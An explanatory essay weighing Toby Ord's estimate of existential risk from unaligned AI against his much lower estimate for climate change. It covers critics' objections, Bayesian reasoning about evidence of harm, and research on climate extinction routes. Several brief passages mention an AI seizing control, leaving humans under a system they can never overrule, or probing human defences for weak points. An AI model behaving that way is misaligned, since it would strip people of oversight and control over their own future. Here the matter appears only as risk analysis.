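# Ranking AI risk above climate risk when the climate evidence is stronger

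## What the charge says and which estimates it targets

Researchers who study existential risk look at events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. Many of them consider AI the most dangerous of these by a wide margin. Critics charge that these researchers rank AI above climate change as a threat to humanity although the evidence for climate risk is far stronger. Climate scientists have measured the warming, traced its causes and documented its damage, while predictions of AI catastrophe concern machines more capable than any that exist.

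Most of the critics have in mind a table in *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of the threats to humanity by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The table lists his estimates of the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gave climate change 1 in 1,000 and "unaligned" AI, meaning roughly AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, 1 in 10. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview with Ord for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, covers most of the table. The remaining rows appear in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary by the forum writer MichaelA.

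| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
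| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

AI comes out a hundred times as dangerous as climate change, and accounts for more than half of the total.

### How Ord means the numbers

Each figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. No one has data on how often civilisations survive the invention of AI. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to confine his subjective estimates to this one table, and that readers who followed the whole book need not feel compelled to share them. He included them because a word like "serious" could mean a chance of one in a million or something far higher.

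He also wrote in the caption that the estimates show the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That margin is too small to change the ranking. If the climate figure were tripled and the AI figure cut to a third, AI would still lead by about eleven to one. MichaelA doubts that anyone can know these quantities so well, and suspects that even the order of magnitude may remain uncertain after years of study. This doubt weakens the large estimates more, because a risk of 1 in 10 could turn out to be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher. If it were a hundred times lower, AI and climate change would tie.

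Ord's 1 in 6 takes into account how much he expects humanity to do about the risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure would be about 1 in 3 if people mostly went on ignoring them. The table therefore combines judgements about physics and computer science with a guess about future politics, and a critic can dispute either.

Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, Ord declined to issue new numbers. The old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had moved far. He said climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for a lower path than the worst projections and because scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen. He called the picture on AI mixed, since the shift to language models had both good and bad effects, the race between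 the largest technology companies was bad, and the new interest from governments was good. A reader who commented on the forum copy of the talk pointed to evidence in the other direction on climate: the official assessments placed serious impacts at lower temperatures in 2022 than in 2014. The same reader advised some scepticism about the graphic that showed this. In a later interview with The Generalist, Ord still put his total at roughly one in six.

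Ord's ranking would matter less if it were only his. In May 2023, hundreds of people with more direct knowledge of AI than he has signed a one-sentence statement, published with Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They called for action on "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't mention climate change, though climate scientists were among those who signed it. Little can be read into the omission, because pandemics and nuclear war were only examples and the signatories didn't commit themselves to any probability or ranking. But the choice of examples does fit a habit of treating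 climate change as a different category of problem.

### Extinction, lost potential and lesser disasters

The category depends on definitions, which people on both sides use inconsistently. Human extinction is the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. In Ord's scheme, those other events are a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that falls far short of extinction. Humanity might lose a large share of its people and still rebuild.

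The wider definition can only push a number up:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(humans survive, but with their potential permanently lost)

The last term is never negative, and for AI it may be large. Ord's chapter on AI risk, reprinted in the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, ends its takeover scenario with the remark that such an outcome "needn't involve the extinction of humanity". People might survive under a system they could never again overrule, and Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that half of his AI catastrophes left survivors. The chance of extinction from AI would then be 1 in 20. His table doesn't give this split, so a reader who cares only about extinction should lower the AI figure but can't tell by how much. The climate figure needs the same adjustment because it also includes unrecoverable collapse.

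Ord dates a catastrophe to the point when humanity irreversibly loses its potential, rather than to when people die. This rule favours a higher estimate for climate change, because this century's total would include warming that became irreversible this century and destroyed civilisation two centuries later.

Even well-informed people drop the distinction. When Robert Wiblin read the table aloud in the 80,000 Hours interview, he introduced the figures as chances of "human extinction", and Ord had to add collapse in his answer. Critics do the same when they describe Ord as ranking hazards by how likely they are to kill everyone.

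Climate change ranks lower mainly because of the distinction between existential and global catastrophe. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a 2023 essay in *Radical Philosophy*, Crary cites Ord's view that thirteen degrees of warming would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 because he thinks even an enormous disaster would probably leave enough people and knowledge for a recovery, but someone who hears only the number may think he means that disaster is improbable.

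The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, rates confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence, from very low to very high, reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least about two chances in three and "very likely" at least nine in ten. Both terms express less certainty than they seem to. When Ord was writing his book, the IPCC considered it likely that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, lay between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. As Ord explains, that left about one chance in six of a value above 4.5 °C.

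A probability estimate can be reasonable even when the evidence behind it is poor. A gambler who has never seen a particular bent coin has poor evidence about how it lands, but may still reasonably put the probability of heads at one half. Ord's table lists probabilities without saying how confident he is in each, so 1 in 10 for AI appears beside 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids as if both rested on the same kind of evidence. His text makes clear that they don't, but the table has circulated more widely than the text.

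### The charge in its critics' words

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once spent several months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made the case early in a 2021 essay for Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. The essay contrasts Ord's "mere 1-in-1,000" for climate with the "far greater" 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines, and links the ranking to money and influence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario, in which warming feeds on itself beyond control. The investor Peter Thiel had complained in 2014 that people thought far too much about climate change and far too little about AI.

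Torres objects to the word "mere" and to longtermism, the view that protecting the people of the far future is a top moral priority, or even the overriding one. If trillions of lives lie ahead, a disaster that humanity survives can look small. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", describing a non-existential breakdown of global civilisation as "a potentially recoverable setback" from the viewpoint of humanity as a whole, and takes this as a reason to distrust that viewpoint. Torres grants that runaway warming is unlikely and does not argue that the climate figure should be much higher.

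Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, accuses Ord and his fellow longtermist William MacAskill of trying to "diminish our sense of the urgency of environmental issues". She thinks their fascination with extinction warps their judgement, so that they give little weight to deaths already happening because those deaths will not end the species. She also challenges their reasoning about extinction itself. Crary reports Ord's view that environmental damage is unlikely to destroy humanity directly and more likely to cause political instability, which could then trigger some other danger. She cannot see why harm that comes indirectly, through war, famine or collapse, should make the environment a lesser concern than a robot takeover.

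Adam Becker, a science journalist, is the bluntest of the three. In a passage from *More Everything Forever* (2025) that readers have posted on Goodreads' *More Everything Forever Quotes* page, he finds it "rather breathtaking" that Ord, an Oxford ethicist, rates the danger from "an ill-defined hypothetical technology" fifty times above that of global warming and nuclear weapons combined. Becker's arithmetic is right, since Ord's estimates are 1 in 10 for AI and 2 in 1,000 for the other two together. "Hypothetical" was a fair description of the systems Ord had in mind, which would surpass humans in almost every domain, though by 2025 people were using AI products every day.

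Put as an argument, the charge runs like this:

1. Scientists have strong evidence that climate change is harming people and will harm many more.
2. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
3. A threat with strong evidence behind it should rank above a threat with weak evidence behind it.
4. Analysts of existential risk rank AI far above climate change.
5. So their ranking is mistaken.

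Ord would accept most of this. He has never disputed the first premise, and the fourth describes his table. He made the second point himself in 2020, when he called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". Asked about that sentence on a November 2025 podcast, preserved as Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), he replied that the case was "certainly less speculative now". He added that experts still disagree about AI far more than about supervolcanoes, and that some bright people in the field think the danger is overblown.

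The third premise is false as it stands, because the strength of the evidence about a risk is separate from the size of the risk. In the reprinted chapter, Ord replies that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a robust case for a tiny one, and he uses asteroids as an example. Astronomers believe they have found every near-Earth asteroid more than ten kilometres across, and have plotted their courses well enough to say that none will hit in the coming century. This excellent evidence supports a very low estimate of the risk. Premises 1 and 2 also concern different outcomes, harm in one and existential catastrophe in the other, and proof of harm is not automatically proof of existential catastrophe.

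Still, the asteroid reply only partly answers the charge. It would be a full answer if scientists had measured the worst case for climate change and found it remote, as they have for asteroids. But Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had expected to show fairly clearly that climate change could not be much of an existential risk, and that this proved harder than he had thought. Calling the AI case speculative also doesn't explain why the risk should be 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000. Ord reaches 1 in 10 by multiplying two further judgements, a 50 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of the future.

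### Three complaints under one name

The numbered argument also hides a difference among the critics, who do not all want the same thing conceded.

One complaint is that the probabilities are wrong. Becker disputes both the AI and climate estimates. He thinks the AI danger is ill-defined and Ord is far too relaxed about heat. Ord had said that models run to about 20 degrees of warming still seemed to leave substantial habitable areas, though he stressed that it would be very bad. Becker counters with Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on the collapse of civilisations, who judges that ten degrees would in the long term mean a mass extinction. The two statements are compatible, since a mass extinction of species need not include humans, but they give very different impressions of how safe the survivors would be. This version of the charge is about facts. It succeeds if the true climate risk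 is so much higher than 1 in 1,000, or the AI risk so much lower than 1 in 10, or both, that the hundredfold gap closes.

A critic can also object that Ord reached his estimates by unequal standards, without taking a position on the estimates themselves. Crary's remark about indirect routes suggests this objection, and Ord's own words give a clearer example. The lack of a known pathway lowers his estimate for nuclear war but not for AI. Ord says he did not rate nuclear war higher partly because there is no known scientific pathway from all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction. In the AI chapter, he writes that nobody can know exactly how a system might seize control, offers one illustrative story, and treats it as a lower bound on what is possible.

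He told Wiblin and his colleagues that engineered pandemics worry him much more than natural ones because somebody may be trying to kill everyone. The same reasoning supports his ranking to some extent, since a hostile and very capable AI system would search for weak points in human defences and a warming atmosphere would not. If that difference is real, not knowing exactly how a catastrophe would happen should reassure people less about AI than about climate or nuclear winter. But this helps only if one already grants that such a system is likely to exist and to be hostile, and both points are in dispute. Applying the same standard to every risk would not settle the order either. A strict standard might lower the AI figure and a loose one might raise the climate figure, but AI could still rank higher in either case.

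The remaining complaint is that the priorities are unjust, and correcting the table would not resolve it. Crary stresses that the harms of climate change fall overwhelmingly on racialised and Indigenous groups, who are exposed to them because of long histories of injustice. She thinks that calling those harms less important because humanity will survive them wrongs the same people again. Torres points to the residents of the Maldives who will lose their homeland and the 18 million people in Bangladesh whom rising seas and storms may displace by 2050. Becker's American publisher, Hachette Book Group, advertises his book with the more practical complaint that the visions of technology billionaires are "distracting us from solving crucial problems like climate change".

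Crary's objection concerns what living people are owed, which a probability of existential catastrophe doesn't measure. A person could therefore accept every estimate Ord published and still agree with her, or share her anger at how the harms are distributed and still think 1 in 10 is about right. Ord's table also isn't a plan for dividing resources among the risks. As MichaelA notes, his estimates mainly concern the scale of each risk, not how much anyone can do about it or how many people are already trying.

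## Why strong evidence of climate harm is weak evidence of extinction

Critics who cite the evidence of climate harm are right that it is strong. In its Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, the IPCC concluded that human activities have unequivocally warmed the planet. It has very high confidence that extreme heat has killed people in every region of the world. It has high confidence that extreme weather has left millions acutely short of food and increasingly drives people from their homes in Africa, Asia and North America, and medium confidence that it increasingly displaces people in Central and South America. Agricultural productivity has kept rising, and the IPCC has only medium confidence that climate change slowed its growth over the past fifty years.

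The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, reports in *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) that the average surface temperature from January to September 2026 was about 1.47 °C above its pre-industrial level. Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026) reports the agency's preliminary estimate that heatwaves, droughts and wildfires caused more than 30,000 excess deaths in Europe. It also gives the agency's figures for Nepal, where a glacier collapse and flash floods killed more than 1,300 people in late August, and for India, where an April heatwave exposed about 146.5 million people to extreme heat. According to *WMO* (2026), by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, the agency also found that extreme weather had weakened food security, deepened poverty and displaced people in many regions.

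The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concludes that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5 °C of warming, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Even on the best path still open, warming would probably peak at 1.7 to 1.8 °C. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the source, UNEP's latest yearly comparison of the emissions cuts governments promise with the cuts needed.

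All of this evidence concerns harm. How much it should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction is a separate question, which probability theory has a standard way to answer.

### How far evidence of harm moves the odds

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it was more to be expected if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A person who learns the evidence should multiply their earlier odds by that ratio:

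odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that climate change can cause human extinction, then considers the record of deaths, lost harvests and displacement. If climate change can kill everyone, harm of this kind was bound to appear by now, so the probability of this evidence is 1. If it can't, heatwaves would still kill frail people and droughts would still ruin farmers, so the probability is nearly as high, say 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, which changes the odds to about 1 to 950 and raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.100 percent to 0.105 percent.

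The 0.95 is invented, and a defender of the charge may want a lower number. With 0.5, the odds become 1 to 500. But Ord's 1 in 10 for AI corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and raising the climate odds from 1 to 1,000 to that level would take a likelihood ratio of about 111. Someone would have to believe that if climate change could not cause human extinction, the damage already seen had less than a 1 percent chance of happening. That is very hard to believe, since droughts and floods killed large numbers of people long before anyone burned coal on an industrial scale.

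The quantity of evidence does not make up for the weakness of each piece. If a hundred studies each had a ratio of 1 / 0.95, multiplying the ratios would raise the odds nearly 170-fold, to about 1 to 6. But multiplying is legitimate only if each study would still favour extinction to that extent for someone who already knew the others, and it wouldn't. Someone who knows that hotter summers kill people in Spain would expect deaths in India too under either hypothesis, so a study that finds them has a ratio very close to 1.

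The same record is overwhelming evidence against a different hypothesis, that climate change is harmless, because this pattern of damage would be extremely improbable if that were true. This may partly explain the charge's appeal. For decades the public argument about climate change was with people who denied the harm, and the evidence of harm was the right reply to them.

Evidence bears on extinction only if it is much more probable in a world where climate change can kill everyone than in one where it can't. A very high climate sensitivity would qualify. Suppose researchers established that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 8 °C, and that value were twenty times more probable if climate change can cause extinction. Odds of 1 to 1,000 that it can would then rise to 1 to 50. A fall in the world's food supply per person, despite better seeds and machinery, would also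 be some evidence. So would climate damage, if it far exceeded what scientists had predicted for the present level of warming.

If a high sensitivity would raise the odds, evidence against one must lower them. Climate scientists have spent decades measuring exactly this.

### From emissions to warming

Ord divides the damage from climate change into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much harm the warming will do. Extinction requires one more step, from enormous harm to the death of the last survivors. The probability of extinction by this route is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the ones before it. If the last step is very unlikely, extinction by this route is too, even if the emissions and warming are nearly certain.

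Researchers long used four standard emissions paths, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Many of the direst projections assume the highest, RCP 8.5. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment estimates warming late this century at about 4.4 °C on the successor to RCP 8.5 and about 2.7 °C on the successor to RCP 4.5, the second-lowest path. By 2024, Ord thought it clear that the world was not following RCP 8.5 and was heading somewhere between the two lowest paths.

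The figures for 2026 support him on the worst case, though his placing now looks slightly hopeful. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP projects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with more afterwards. Fully delivering national pledges would lower this to 2.6 °C, and also meeting the additional net-zero targets would lower it to about 2.1 °C. Current policies thus lead to roughly the second-lowest path rather than below it. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives one reason why the highest path has become less likely: emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 but only 0.8 percent a year since 2016. UNEP adds that solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

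The decline in projected warming has stalled recently. UNEP's projection for current policies fell from 3.1 °C to 2.8 °C between its 2024 and 2025 editions, with changes of method accounting for 0.1 °C of the drop, according to the abstract of *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). In 2026 the projection for current policies did not change, and the projection for pledges got worse. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), the UNEP report's co-author Anne Olhoff blames the withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions. The most optimistic paths are also no longer possible, because governments did not make the cuts they assumed. This is bad news for anyone worried about damage, but the risk of extinction depends on the upper end of the range of projected warming.

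The main uncertainty about how much warming the carbon will produce is climate sensitivity, the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide acting alone would cause about 1.2 °C, but extra water vapour and changes in cloud cover amplify the warming, and clouds are especially hard to model. The IPCC's older "likely" range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C had hardly changed in forty years. In the Sixth Assessment the IPCC narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C and judged it 95 percent likely that the true value is below 5 °C. Ord points out that this improvement differs in kind from the one in emissions. People's actions lowered the emissions path, whereas if the new range is right, the climate was never as sensitive as the old upper values allowed.

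James Hansen, the NASA scientist who warned the US Congress about warming in 1988, does not accept the new range, and argued with colleagues in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025) that sensitivity is about 4.5 °C. The planet's energy imbalance, the excess of incoming solar energy over the heat that escapes to space, gives this view some support. It has grown by 0.3 watts per square metre per decade since 2001, compared with 0.13 per decade since 1960, according to the WMO figures in National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026). A sensitive climate would help to explain the acceleration, but so would cleaner air, because some kinds of pollution reflect sunlight. If Hansen is right, current policies could bring warming closer to 4 °C than to 3 °C. His sensitivity estimate is still below the 5 °C that the IPCC considers an unlikely extreme.

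John Halstead combined estimates of emissions and climate sensitivity in a research report for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He estimated that warming under current policy would most likely be about 2.7 °C, with a 5 percent chance of 4 °C and well below a 1 percent chance of 6 °C. The chance of 6 °C had once seemed to be more than 10 percent.

These figures have held up fairly well. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, lowered its projection for current policies from 2.7 °C to 2.6 °C in late 2025. UNEP's 2.8 °C is a little higher, but UNEP usually quotes a level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below, so its central estimate is lower. GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), a Polish press account of UNEP's report, gives a 10 percent risk of more than 3.4 °C. The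 chance of 4 °C must be smaller, so Halstead's 5 percent remains reasonable.

He also asked what would happen if people burned all the fossil fuels they could recover. Estimates of the recoverable carbon range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes. Some researchers had assumed 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes in the ground, but much of that is coal that nobody could extract. Burning all the recoverable carbon would most likely warm the planet by 7 °C, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5 °C.

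A rule of thumb in UNEP's 2026 summary gives almost the same central figure. Every 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five years of emissions at today's rate, adds around 0.1 °C to peak warming. Burning three trillion tonnes of carbon would release about 11 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide and add roughly 5.5 °C to the 1.4 °C of warming that has already happened. This is far outside the conditions in which the rule has been tested, so the agreement is only a rough check. Burning that much carbon would take about 275 years at today's rate. Halstead found it hard to construct a plausible scenario in which this happens, because coal mining would have to advance greatly while cheap clean energy stopped improving.

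### Three direct routes to extinction

If the warming happens anyway, a direct route to extinction would be one in which heat or its physical effects kill people without war or political collapse playing a part. The possible direct routes that researchers discuss most are a runaway greenhouse effect, lethal humid heat and crop failure.

A runaway greenhouse would leave no survivors. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, which evaporates more water. Ordinarily, a hotter planet also radiates more heat to space, which limits this feedback. Past a certain point, the vapour stops that radiation from increasing, and the temperature climbs until the oceans boil away. In the models that Halstead reviewed, carbon dioxide would have to pass at least 3,000 parts per million to trigger this. The concentration in 2025 was 426.8 parts per million, according to WMO figures in National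 Herald, and it has risen by about 2 parts per million a year since 1992. Even at 3 parts per million a year, reaching 3,000 would take more than 850 years, and recoverable fossil fuels would run out first.

Life has also survived several periods when global temperatures were 17 °C or more above today's. This comparison slightly understates today's risk, because the sun was fainter then. A less extreme possibility is a "moist greenhouse", in which the climate becomes extremely hot and humid but the oceans remain. One forum commenter argued that such a shift could take hold within decades and that this justified Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000. Halstead replied that his own passage on the moist greenhouse needed revision, but he still thought Ord's figure was too high.

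A lower and more troubling threshold is the breakup of the low, bright cloud decks that cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, these decks broke up at around 1,200 to 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, adding about 8 °C to the roughly 5 °C that the carbon dioxide would already have caused. Ord called 13 °C of warming an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Halstead thought it plausible that hundreds of millions of people would die, and noted that nobody had studied the effects of such heat. But even on RCP 8.5 the concentration reaches only about 940 parts per million by 2100, and at an increase of 3 parts per million a year, it would take some 260 years to get from today's level to 1,200.

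Humid heat has a sharper biological limit. People shed heat by sweating, and sweat cools the body only if it evaporates. Scientists track this danger with wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. When it reaches 35 °C, even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats and dies within hours. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) that about 7 °C of global warming would bring such conditions to small areas, and that 11 to 12 °C would bring them to most places where people now live.

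The true limit is probably lower. In a 2022 study, Daniel Vecellio and colleagues put healthy young adults in a heated chamber and found that their core temperatures began to climb uncontrollably at a wet-bulb temperature of around 31 °C in humid air. Large areas would therefore become dangerous well before 7 °C of warming. People at high latitudes or altitudes, or with reliable cooling, would still live below the limit, and in most places the deadly conditions would come in spells. Humid heat could kill a huge number of people in the tropics and empty much of the region without threatening people in northern Canada.

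Humid heat is also an example of why the likelihood ratio is so close to 1. Ordinary heatwaves kill frail people at temperatures that most of their neighbours survive. We can therefore learn a lot from the European deaths of 2026 about how vulnerable old and sick people are, but almost nothing about whether any place on Earth would remain survivable at 10 °C of warming.

Crop failure has no single physical threshold. It would cause extinction only if food production fell so far, in so many places at once, that no group anywhere could feed itself. The studies Halstead relied on still project more food per person at 4 °C of warming than today, because improvements in farming outweigh the damage from heat and drought. These projections are global averages, and he expected low-latitude countries that depend on rain-fed farming to suffer badly. They also assume that trade and technical progress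 continue.

In a far more pessimistic 2023 study of extreme warming, Catherine Richards and colleagues estimated that a rise of 8 to 12 °C or more by 2100 would starve 5 to 6 billion people. A forum critic objected that they held cropland area fixed, although farmers would presumably plough new land as the far north warmed. Even at the upper estimate, about 2 billion of today's 8 billion people would survive. For climate change to cause extinction, something else would have to happen to the survivors, such as a war, a pandemic or a collapse from which they never recover.

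The clouds would break up only after about 5 °C of warming, and the worst outcomes in the studies of humid heat and starvation occur at 8 °C or more. Current policies imply 2.8 °C by the end of this century. All three dangers depend on the same unlikely conditions, either very high emissions or very high climate sensitivity, so their risks can't be added as if they were independent. Halstead built several models of direct extinction risk and struggled to get any of them above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

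### Whether 1 in 1,000 is already too high

If Halstead is right, the climate estimate in Ord's table is too high, not too low as its critics claim. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, makes this argument in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of blog posts whose first case study is Ord's climate estimate. Ord's discussion, he argues, doesn't identify a mechanism that would justify a risk as high as 1 in 1,000, and Halstead, who searched for one at much greater length, reached a far lower estimate. Thorstad also distinguishes catastrophe from existential catastrophe. Those who care most about the far future consider existential catastrophe incomparably worse, so they in particular should demand evidence that a hazard can cause it.

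A reader of Thorstad's blog defended Ord by arguing that his method differed from Halstead's. Halstead worked through scenarios, while Ord started with a general expectation about how often a species like ours dies out and adjusted it for what he had learned about the climate. This method doesn't require a worked-out mechanism, and it allows for mechanisms no one has thought of. But Ord still needs a reason to choose 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, and the evidence on emissions and climate sensitivity has since become more reassuring.

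The two estimates are also closer than they look. Ord's figure covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so it is not comparable to Halstead's estimate for direct extinction alone. Halstead separately estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by indirect routes, chiefly war between great powers. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, whose author accepts his conclusion, quotes his best guess of about 1 in 100,000 and his comment that "I struggle to get the risk above 1 in 1,000." Ord's figure is therefore at the very top of the range that Halstead could defend.

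Replacing Ord's climate figure with Halstead's best guess would make AI ten thousand times as dangerous as climate change instead of a hundred times. That ratio is right only if the AI figure is right, and Thorstad doubts that figure too. He reviewed a well-known report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and assigned a much lower probability than Carlsmith did. A reader persuaded by Thorstad would lower both the AI and climate figures in the table, and could end up with almost any ratio between them.

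Even people who shared Halstead's general view criticized his confidence. One forum reader agreed that the risk was low but doubted that this kind of reasoning could justify more than 99.9 percent certainty. When Halstead posted a summary of the report in 2022, other commenters complained that it hardly engaged with peer-reviewed research on climate change as a global catastrophic risk. They named papers by Simon Beard and colleagues, Richards and colleagues, and Luke Kemp and colleagues, who had just argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists had left the worst outcomes dangerously unexplored. Kemp has also written a book chapter on the subject, *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, which opens with a 1988 conference declaration that ranked climate risks second only to a global nuclear war.

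Halstead's critics objected partly to his scholarship. They said that if he had refuted these papers, he should have cited them, and that he should have published his reviewers' comments. They also objected to his method of sorting risks into direct and indirect effects of warming, which they thought overlooked the fragility of the society itself. Researchers who study systemic risk look at how one failure sets off others, and at how exposed and vulnerable a society is when a shock arrives.

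Halstead answered that the report dealt with the papers' main arguments in various places, that *Climate Endgame* had come out only a couple of weeks earlier, and that direct and indirect effects together cover every possible case. He said that specialists had reviewed his work, including Matthew Huber, who helped calculate the limits of humid heat, but acknowledged that they might not agree with all of it. He asked his critics to say which of his claims was wrong and how the missing literature would change his conclusions, but they thought he was shifting the burden of proof onto them.

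Halstead's argument is stronger than his critics' on the direct routes. The amount of carbon dioxide needed for a runaway greenhouse doesn't depend on how fragile societies are, and his critics identified no physical route that he had missed. His division into direct and indirect effects covers every case, but his estimate for either could still be wrong. His estimate of indirect risk relies on a model of great-power war, and he acknowledges that much of the research relevant to it doesn't exist. The omitted papers are mostly about indirect risk, and 1 in 100,000 is a very low estimate for a risk that so few people have studied.

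## Whether climate-driven collapse could end in extinction

Most researchers who think climate change could end humanity worry about indirect effects, such as famine, war or the collapse of states, rather than the heat itself killing everyone. For this to happen, warming would have to cause a worldwide collapse, and the collapse would have to end in extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Most of the research is about the first step.

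### The case in *Climate Endgame*

*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, is the best-known argument that climate-driven collapse could end in extinction, and it gives four reasons for concern. Climate change played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies, and in all five great mass extinctions. It could trigger other disasters, such as international wars or new epidemics. It could strain many systems at once, until their failures reinforce one another and spread between countries, as in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. It could also create "latent risk", which is damage that a stable world can manage but that would stop survivors from recovering after, say, a nuclear war.

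According to the paper, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070 on a medium-high path for emissions and population. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Many of the places that would become this hot are in states that are already unstable. The paper also reports that in the four largest maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of the crop rises from 7 percent at 2 °C of warming to 86 percent at 4 °C.

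"Climate Endgame" calls for research and gives no probability of extinction, so it can't be used to replace Ord's 1 in 1,000 with another number. It defines an extinction threat as "a plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk", and acknowledges that "plausible" and "significant" are ambiguous. The historical evidence doesn't settle the matter either. When past societies collapsed, people survived. The mass extinctions are a closer parallel, but some unfolded over thousands of years, and the species that died out could not farm, store food or build shelter.

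### Whether researchers neglect the worst cases

Kemp and his co-authors support their complaint of neglect with counts of published research. Text-mining of IPCC reports found that warming of 3 °C or more gets less coverage than its likelihood warrants. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 189 discussed more extreme health effects or the systemic risks of famine, migration and conflict. Kemp's team attributes the neglect partly to the Paris targets, which drew attention to 1.5 and 2 °C, and partly to a scientific culture that avoids drama.

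Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, a letter to the same journal, replied that researchers already give extreme scenarios too much attention. By their count, RCP 8.5 and its successor make up about half of all scenario mentions in the impacts volumes of the last two IPCC assessments. They also objected that the scenario behind the 2 billion figure assumes the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100.

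The two sides counted different things, and both may be right. Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, came close to saying so in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022). He thought there were more high-emissions studies than Kemp's team recognised, but that most covered only direct impacts and not the famine and war that could follow. The objection to the 2 billion figure is partly fair, because the projection assumes 2.8 °C of warming by about 2070. That much warming is still quite possible, but probably not until around 2100, when UNEP expects current policies to lead to it.

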